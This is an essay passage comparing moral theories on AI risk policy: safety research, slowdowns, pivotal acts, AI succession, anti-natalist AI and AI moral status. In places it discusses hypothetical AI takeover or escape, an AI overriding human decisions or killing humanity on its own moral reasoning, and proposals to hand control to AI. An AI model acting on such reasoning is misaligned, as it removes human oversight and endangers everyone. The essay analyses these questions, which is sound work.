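On every view in the table, developers should study whether they can control their models. To a longtermist, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else the same money could buy. A consequentialist who counts only existing people favors this research because it lowers the risk without delaying new medicines. The two might disagree about research that mainly helped a company release its next model sooner. For a deontologist, safety research is part of the care a developer owes the people it endangers. A contractualist would add that anyone could reject a principle that exposed everyone to a risk of death to save a few companies money.

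Rights-based and consequentialist views differ when the money comes from a donor who endangers nobody. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we should usually choose whatever is best for the far future, which favours research against extinction. Someone who counts only existing people would compare the cost of each life saved. If 10 billion dollars lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, each life saved would cost about 1,200 dollars, less than the several thousand dollars that GiveWell usually estimates for bed nets. If the research were a hundredth as effective, each life would cost 120,000 dollars, and the donor should buy nets instead. A deontologist can admire the donor without thinking that anyone could demand her money. Contractualists such as those Curran describes would usually help a few people in great danger first.

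Outside audits are less divisive because they cost little compared with training a frontier model. Deontologists and contractualists think developers owe evidence of safety to the people they endanger. Consequentialists support audits because they can help prevent disasters, though a consequentialist who counts only existing people would object to an audit that delayed a cure for years to remove a tiny risk.

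The two kinds of consequentialist disagree much more about a coordinated slowdown. If civilisation could last a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of the total value. A longtermist would accept that in return for any larger reduction in the risk of extinction. A consequentialist who counts only people alive now would also consider how many of them would die during the delay. About 68 million people a year may die over the coming decade. If superhuman AI would have saved them all, which is a generous assumption, the delay would lead to 680 million deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent would save only 83 million existing people in expectation, but lowering it from 20 to 10 percent would save 830 million.

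Bostrom's paper on AI timing, which counts only existing people, often recommends a pause of months or a few years. He left out a planned longtermist analysis because the paper was already long. Deontologists first ask whether developers may continue at all. In their view, developers who can't show that their systems are safe should stop, and a state may make them stop if its measures are necessary and proportionate. A contractualist can justify a delay to people who will die waiting only if it makes AI development safer.

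Suppose a company's entry into the AI race raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 11 percent and brings cures forward by five years. The added risk means 83 million expected deaths among existing people, while the earlier cures save up to 340 million. Someone who counts only existing people could therefore approve, but a longtermist would strongly object. A deontologist would ask whether the company protects the same people it endangers, and whether a safer option would protect them just as well. A contractualist would look for anyone the company leaves much worse off, such as a healthy child who gains little from getting the cures early.

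Consequentialists could support a pivotal act, such as burning all GPUs, if it was certain to work, whether they count future people or only existing ones. But the act would also postpone any cures that AI might bring. To someone who counts only existing people, a 2 percent risk of extinction might not justify that delay, while a 50 percent risk probably would. A deontologist would forbid the act unless catastrophe was likely, imminent and impossible to stop by gentler means, because patients whose hospitals lose their chips have a claim not to be killed. If extinction were 90 percent likely, even those patients might have better odds with the act than without it, and a contractualist could justify it to them. If extinction were 5 percent likely, a patient who was sure to die when the chips burned could reasonably object.

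### Agreement on what, why, how much and who pays

A deontologist and a longtermist can both support safety research by AI developers but disagree about how to conduct it. Suppose a developer could finish its safety research much sooner by letting a faulty model run a hospital's drug pumps without telling the patients, five of whom would probably die. A deontologist would not approve, but a longtermist would have to if they thought that this would slightly lower the risk of extinction and that nobody would find out.

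People can also support the same policy for different reasons. Suppose auditors discover that a model nearly escaped last year. The company has fixed the fault, other developers would learn nothing from the story, and publishing it would frighten the public. A consequentialist who supports transparency because it prevents disasters has no reason to want the story published. A deontologist might still insist on publication, because the company put people in danger and those people have a claim to know.

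Even when rights-based and consequentialist views agree on a policy and the reason for it, they may disagree about how much safety spending is enough. Suppose a developer has spent a billion dollars on safety, and a second billion would remove a remaining 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. That would save 83,000 existing people in expectation. If the same money would save 200,000 people from malaria, a consequentialist who counts only existing people would spend it on malaria prevention. A longtermist would spend it on safety, and perhaps a third and fourth billion too. A deontologist wouldn't let the company give to charity instead of making its own product safe, but she might let it stop spending once the risk was acceptably low, even if spending more would do much more good.

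Finally, the two views can differ on who should pay to reduce a risk. Suppose Vera would have to sell her car to build a fence for her tiger, whereas her rich neighbour would hardly notice the expense. A consequentialist would rather the neighbour paid, unless that would encourage other people to keep tigers. Most deontologists would say Vera should sell the car, since she brought the tiger. Similarly, a government could pay AI inspectors through a general tax or a levy on developers. The general tax would charge people for protection from a danger that someone else had created.

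### If AI systems inherited the world

Longtermists often treat AI like an asteroid, because either could end humanity and, with it, everything future people might have achieved. But an asteroid could leave no intelligent life behind, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. Some critics conclude that the usual case for delaying AI isn't utilitarian. They argue that utilitarians care about welfare, whoever has it, so if the AI systems were conscious and happy, much of the future's value would survive. Only someone who cared about the human species for its own sake would consider this outcome as bad as extinction by asteroid.

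On this argument, the remaining stakes are mostly the lives of people who already exist. If the risk is fairly low, they may lose more from delays to better medicine than they gain in safety. The critics accept that a utilitarian could defend delay, for example by showing that the AI systems would be unconscious or miserable, but complain that supporters of delay seldom try to show this.

Supporters of delay reply that nobody has shown the opposite either, and that AI systems may care about nothing that humans value. The critics answer that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one. But it doesn't seem quite symmetrical, because humans at least want to be happy, and often want their children to be. An AI system pursuing some accidental goal would have no reason to create happy minds, and most ways of using a galaxy's resources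 would not produce them.

The critics' argument also requires the two civilisations to be nearly equal in expected value. Suppose again that a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future's value and lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point. A longtermist should accept the delay unless she expects the AI civilisation to be worth at least 99.9999 percent as much as the human one. If she expects it to be worth 90 percent as much, the expected gain from the delay is 100,000 times the loss. But if she expects it to be worth more than the human one, she should welcome a takeover. The decision then depends on a guess about the happiness of beings that don't exist yet, which is uncomfortable for a moral theory.

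Critics of delay also compare an AI takeover to the passing of generations, since everyone alive today will die and people who don't exist yet will inherit the world. Supporters of delay reply that the next generation will share many of our values because we raise it, while AI systems may not. The comparison also ignores how the inheritance happens. A son who kills his father to get the farm wrongs him, unlike a son who inherits it when his father dies naturally, even if both run it equally well.

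A deontologist therefore need not value the species for its own sake. She can say that AI developers may not expose living people to a grave risk of death, regardless of who comes after them. The critics' thought experiment fits this view. In one future, everyone alive gets another hundred happy years, dies peacefully and leaves the world to sentient aliens. In the other, everyone alive dies in agony after two terrible years, but a new population of humans replaces them. Most people would probably choose the first, which suggests that they care more about themselves and their families than about the species.

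### Utilitarians in the AI industry

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presents utilitarians at AI companies as a danger to humanity because they might accept AI successors. A forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, names the essay's author as Dan Hendrycks, who helped to propose MAIM. The essay is about total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of wellbeing. If AI systems could get more pleasure than humans from the same energy, a total utilitarian should prefer to give that energy to the AI systems.

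Hendrycks worries that utilitarians at AI companies would accept some risk of human extinction to keep open the possibility of an enormously happy future, though he doesn't claim that they want humans to die out. If voters chose to keep humans in charge, for example, a utilitarian employee might release an AI system that she trusted more than the voters.

He cites as evidence Critch's estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think it will be fitter to survive. He also lists friendships and marriages between people at AI companies and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The AI researcher David Krueger gave a similar warning to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying in testimony on openparliament.ca that some people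 in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next step in evolution.

Some AI researchers do hold such views. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we shouldn't resist it. But Hendrycks himself classes Sutton as an accelerationist, someone who wants more intelligence in the universe, and not as a utilitarian. Critch's figures are his own estimates. They don't show how many of the 10 percent are utilitarians or what any of them would do, and a person's marriage shows even less about what she would do.

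Some participants in the forum discussion objected that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction. Others objected that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because she doubts that AI systems will be happy, or conscious at all. A third objection was that a system that escapes its makers' control won't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wants happy AI successors needs to solve the same safety problem first. This gives utilitarians a reason for caution now, but the reason would no longer apply once they thought the problem was solved, which is when Hendrycks fears them most.

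The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions because they could become wiser and more virtuous than people. Developers would first need strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming, and would have to test them on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Humans could keep nearby resources while AI systems used distant regions of space to produce as much value as possible. A utilitarian who followed these conditions wouldn't secretly release an AI system to overrule an election.

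The proposal that humans give up control supports part of Hendrycks's case. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the stakes are so large that the harm of disenfranchising humans can hardly outweigh them. Someone who believes in rights would ask whether people had agreed to give up control, and wouldn't treat their refusal as a minor objection. The proposal looks better to such a person if elected governments hand over decisions gradually and can take them back, though at some point they might no longer be able to.

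Hendrycks is also unimpressed by compromises. In one, from a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, AI systems get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks says this would leave humans in a terrarium. The human share would still be very large, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and 0.01 percent of them would be ten million. But he is right that humans would depend on the AI systems to keep the bargain.

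One participant in the discussion complained that Hendrycks thinks impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads. Slave owners wouldn't have liked where it led either. This is a good warning, though philosophers often test theories by their conclusions, as when they reject a theory that would let the surgeon in Transplant operate. But the surgeon's critics are defending his victim, whereas the slave owners were defending their own power. Opponents of replacement are partly defending themselves, but they are also the people who would die.

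His remedy also raises a problem about rights. He suggests that the US government should block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI systems can do more of the research. A government may justifiably stop an employee from releasing a dangerous system, whatever her reasons. It would be much harder to justify excluding people from a profession for their moral beliefs, particularly when many who hold those beliefs have spent years trying to prevent extinction.

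In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes replacing utilitarianism with his own theory, in which an agent should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each individual is connected to the agent's own pattern of information. This would let a mother put her own child first, and humans put humanity before AI successors.

The same blogger who wants to hand decisions to AI attacks the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. On Hendrycks's illustrative figures, a person should care roughly 360 billion times as much about herself as about a foreign stranger, far more than most people would call common sense. The theory also protects the Kenyan farmer less than utilitarianism does, because an American developer could give her life almost no weight, even though her claim not to be endangered doesn't depend on how much she resembles the developer.

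A simpler alternative is to accept that utilitarians are right about value and still side with humans. *Why I am not a successionist* agrees that a utilitarian should let a value-maximising AI replace us, but opposes this out of loyalty to humans, like the loyalty that leads people to prefer their family to similar strangers. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a related thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which benevolent and far-sighted aliens conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought we would be right to resist. Loyalty may explain why humans should take the human side, but the aliens don't share that loyalty. A right not to be killed explains why they should leave us alone.

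If replacing humanity with AI systems means killing people or taking power from them by force, deontologists and contractualists have a clear objection, however happy the successors would be. Their objection is much weaker if people stop having children, live out their lives in comfort and leave the world to the AI systems.

### Whether deontologists favour survival

D'Alessandro goes further and argues that some versions of deontology count in favour of extinction. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. This supports an argument for anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong.

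1. Anyone who creates a person causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a typical life aren't dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to create people.

The philosopher David Benatar has a better-known argument for the same conclusion, but he relies on the claim that most lives are very bad. The argument here requires only that a typical life isn't overwhelmingly good.

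A second argument for anti-natalism relies on consent. Seana Shiffrin, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people below. One bar breaks a man's arm. He may end up glad to have the gold, but the rich man had no right to injure him without his consent. Parents similarly expose a child to illness, grief and death to give her the good things in life, and they can't ask her first.

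A parent can reject the third premise when the same person receives the harms and the benefits and has no earlier wishes to override. The man under the plane was already living his own life and might have wanted to be left alone, but nobody is in that position before being conceived. This is a better answer than comparing conception to having a baby vaccinated, which also hurts him without his consent. The vaccine protects the baby from something worse, whereas a child who is never conceived doesn't need protecting from anything.

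Accepting anti-natalism does not justify endangering people who are already alive. A couple who accept it should stay childless, but they may not sterilise their neighbours, because moral constraints are usually understood to govern only a person's own actions. They should also oppose an AI company that might kill everyone, since an unwanted death wrongs the victim even if her parents were wrong to create her. Anti-natalists and other deontologists can therefore agree about the duties of AI developers.

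Rights-based and consequentialist views disagree about human survival. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), finds no obvious contractualist objection if everyone chooses to stop having children, because people who never exist can't reject a principle. A deontologist who wants humanity to continue needs another reason. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many things we do, such as working for a more just society, would lose much of their point if nobody came after us. This is a reason to care about future people, but it doesn't give them a right to be born.

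D'Alessandro is mainly concerned about what would happen if developers gave such principles to a powerful AI system. A system that considered it wrong to create people might expect that humans would use it to settle other galaxies, and that it would thereby help create 10^23 people or more. Some philosophers hold that a person may violate a few rights now if that is the only way to keep herself from violating many more later. A system that followed this rule might kill ten billion humans to avoid helping to create those future people, which it would judge far worse. If its rules forbade killing, it might instead use its great persuasive skill to convince people to stop having children.

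Other deontological rules would be dangerous in different ways. Some philosophers who reject all aggregation recommend a weighted lottery when one can't save everyone. D'Alessandro calculates that if an AI system used such a lottery to choose between letting all of humanity die and letting half of it die, the chance of extinction would be one in three.

People rarely follow their moral theories to extreme conclusions. A philosophy student whose principles seemed to require human extinction would probably decide she had made a mistake. Her friends would also object, and the police would intervene if she tried to act on it. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on an AI system to have the same common sense and self-doubt. This may underestimate systems that learn from a huge range of human judgements instead of a short list of rules, but nobody yet knows how such a system would behave once it had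 the power to act on a strange conclusion.

A moral principle that reasonably describes what humans owe one another can still be dangerous as an instruction for a machine. D'Alessandro recommends putting safety before moral correctness when a catastrophe is possible, partly because we can usually relax a safety measure later but can't reverse extinction. A developer that follows this advice might build a system that defers to human decisions even when its own moral reasoning favors a different choice. If the system could be wronged, the developer would also need to justify that restriction.

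### Claims that AI systems might have

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, argues that companies may soon build systems that some reasonable people will think deserve the same moral consideration as humans and others will think deserve far less. We may sacrifice human interests for machines that have none worth the sacrifice if we mistakenly treat these systems as persons, or commit terrible wrongs against them if they are persons and we treat them as tools.

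If AI systems had moral status, safety research would be one of the first activities in doubt. Engineers deceive a model about whether it is being tested, put it through thousands of staged emergencies, retrain it if they dislike its answers and delete the copies they no longer need. Anyone who did this to a human would be guilty of imprisonment and much worse. Hendrycks points out that an AI system can be copied, paused or merged with another, so deleting one of a thousand identical copies may not be much like killing a person. But a copy's suffering would still matter, and a thousand copies in pain might be worse than one.

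A consequentialist would count the model's suffering, but the chance of saving 8.3 billion people would usually outweigh it unless there were enormous numbers of models. A deontologist couldn't dismiss the model's claims so quickly, since the testers may be using it as a mere means. Deontologists might therefore place the strictest limits on tests that protect humans, even though they are often also the strictest about exposing humans to danger. A contractualist would have to decide whether the model can reject principles itself, or whether someone should do so on its behalf, as a trustee might for an infant.

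Having claims doesn't entitle an AI system to endanger others. Doctors may isolate a woman with a deadly infection, even though she has done nothing wrong, if nothing gentler would protect people. They owe her decent conditions and regular reviews, and must release her once she is no longer dangerous. Developers could owe a confined AI system similar treatment. This would allow tests and controls that were necessary for safety, but would rule out treating the system cruelly because it was convenient.

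The developer is in a worse position than the doctors because it created the patient. Schwitzgebel holds that we would owe a humanlike AI more than a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. He rejects the view, which some people hold, that an AI system would have weaker claims on us because it owes us its existence. A couple who knew that any child of theirs would have to spend her life in a locked ward would have a strong reason not to conceive her. Likewise, if a company can make a superhuman system safe only by imprisoning it, and the system may be a person, the company has one more reason not to build it.

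Political rights raise a separate difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving them to digital minds, which might eventually be so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. If every copy had a vote, a company could outvote humanity by making ten billion copies overnight. A deontologist can oppose giving AI systems the vote and still accept that they matter morally, just as children have a full claim not to be tortured but can't vote. However, AI systems might understand politics better than any adult, in which case incompetence wouldn't be a good reason to exclude them forever.

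### Acting under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which of these views is right, or how many kinds of beings can have claims. When all the views that someone takes seriously recommend the same act, she doesn't need to choose between them. For example, a regulator can require safety research and outside audits without first deciding whether future people count or why constraints exist. She only has to watch for cases where the views disagree, like that of the hospital pumps.

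Even when two views disagree, one action can sometimes satisfy both. If a longtermist thinks a donor must fund safety research and a deontologist thinks she may, funding it satisfies both. If one view forbids a risky experiment and another merely permits it, not running it satisfies both. Hard cases arise when one view requires what another forbids, or when two views require spending the same money on different things.

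Suppose a donor has 3,000 dollars and gives 60 percent credence to a contractualism that favours bed nets and 40 percent to longtermism. If she follows the view she finds more likely, she will spend everything on nets. This is simple, but it gives no weight to longtermism. If she instead divides her money in proportion to her credences, she will give 1,800 dollars to nets and 1,200 to safety research.

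William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend a method more like expected value. On their view, where theories can be compared, a person should multiply how strongly each theory favours an option by her credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. But a longtermist sees trillions of lives at stake, so even 1 percent credence in longtermism could outweigh everything else. The donor would then give all her money to safety, acting on the Stakes Principle even if she had rejected it. She could object that there is no common scale for comparing a longtermist's trillions of lives with a deontologist's constraint.

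Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, in which each view gets seats in proportion to one's credence in it and its delegates bargain. Bostrom suggests that the perspective of existing people might be one caucus in it. The other delegates might accept his short pause before deployment as a compromise between a long delay and none. Longtermists might give up sabotage, which deontologists oppose most strongly, in return for a large research budget.

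Bargaining works less well for indivisible choices, such as whether to carry out a pivotal act, than for choices such as how a donor splits her money. D'Alessandro's point about reversibility helps here. Someone who holds back from burning the world's GPUs may still be able to do it later if she becomes convinced that it is right, but if she burns them, she can't bring back the patients who die as a result. The same reasoning usually favours waiting before launching a superhuman system. But waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die of diseases in the meantime, and if a saboteur waits too long, someone else may launch a system that kills everyone.
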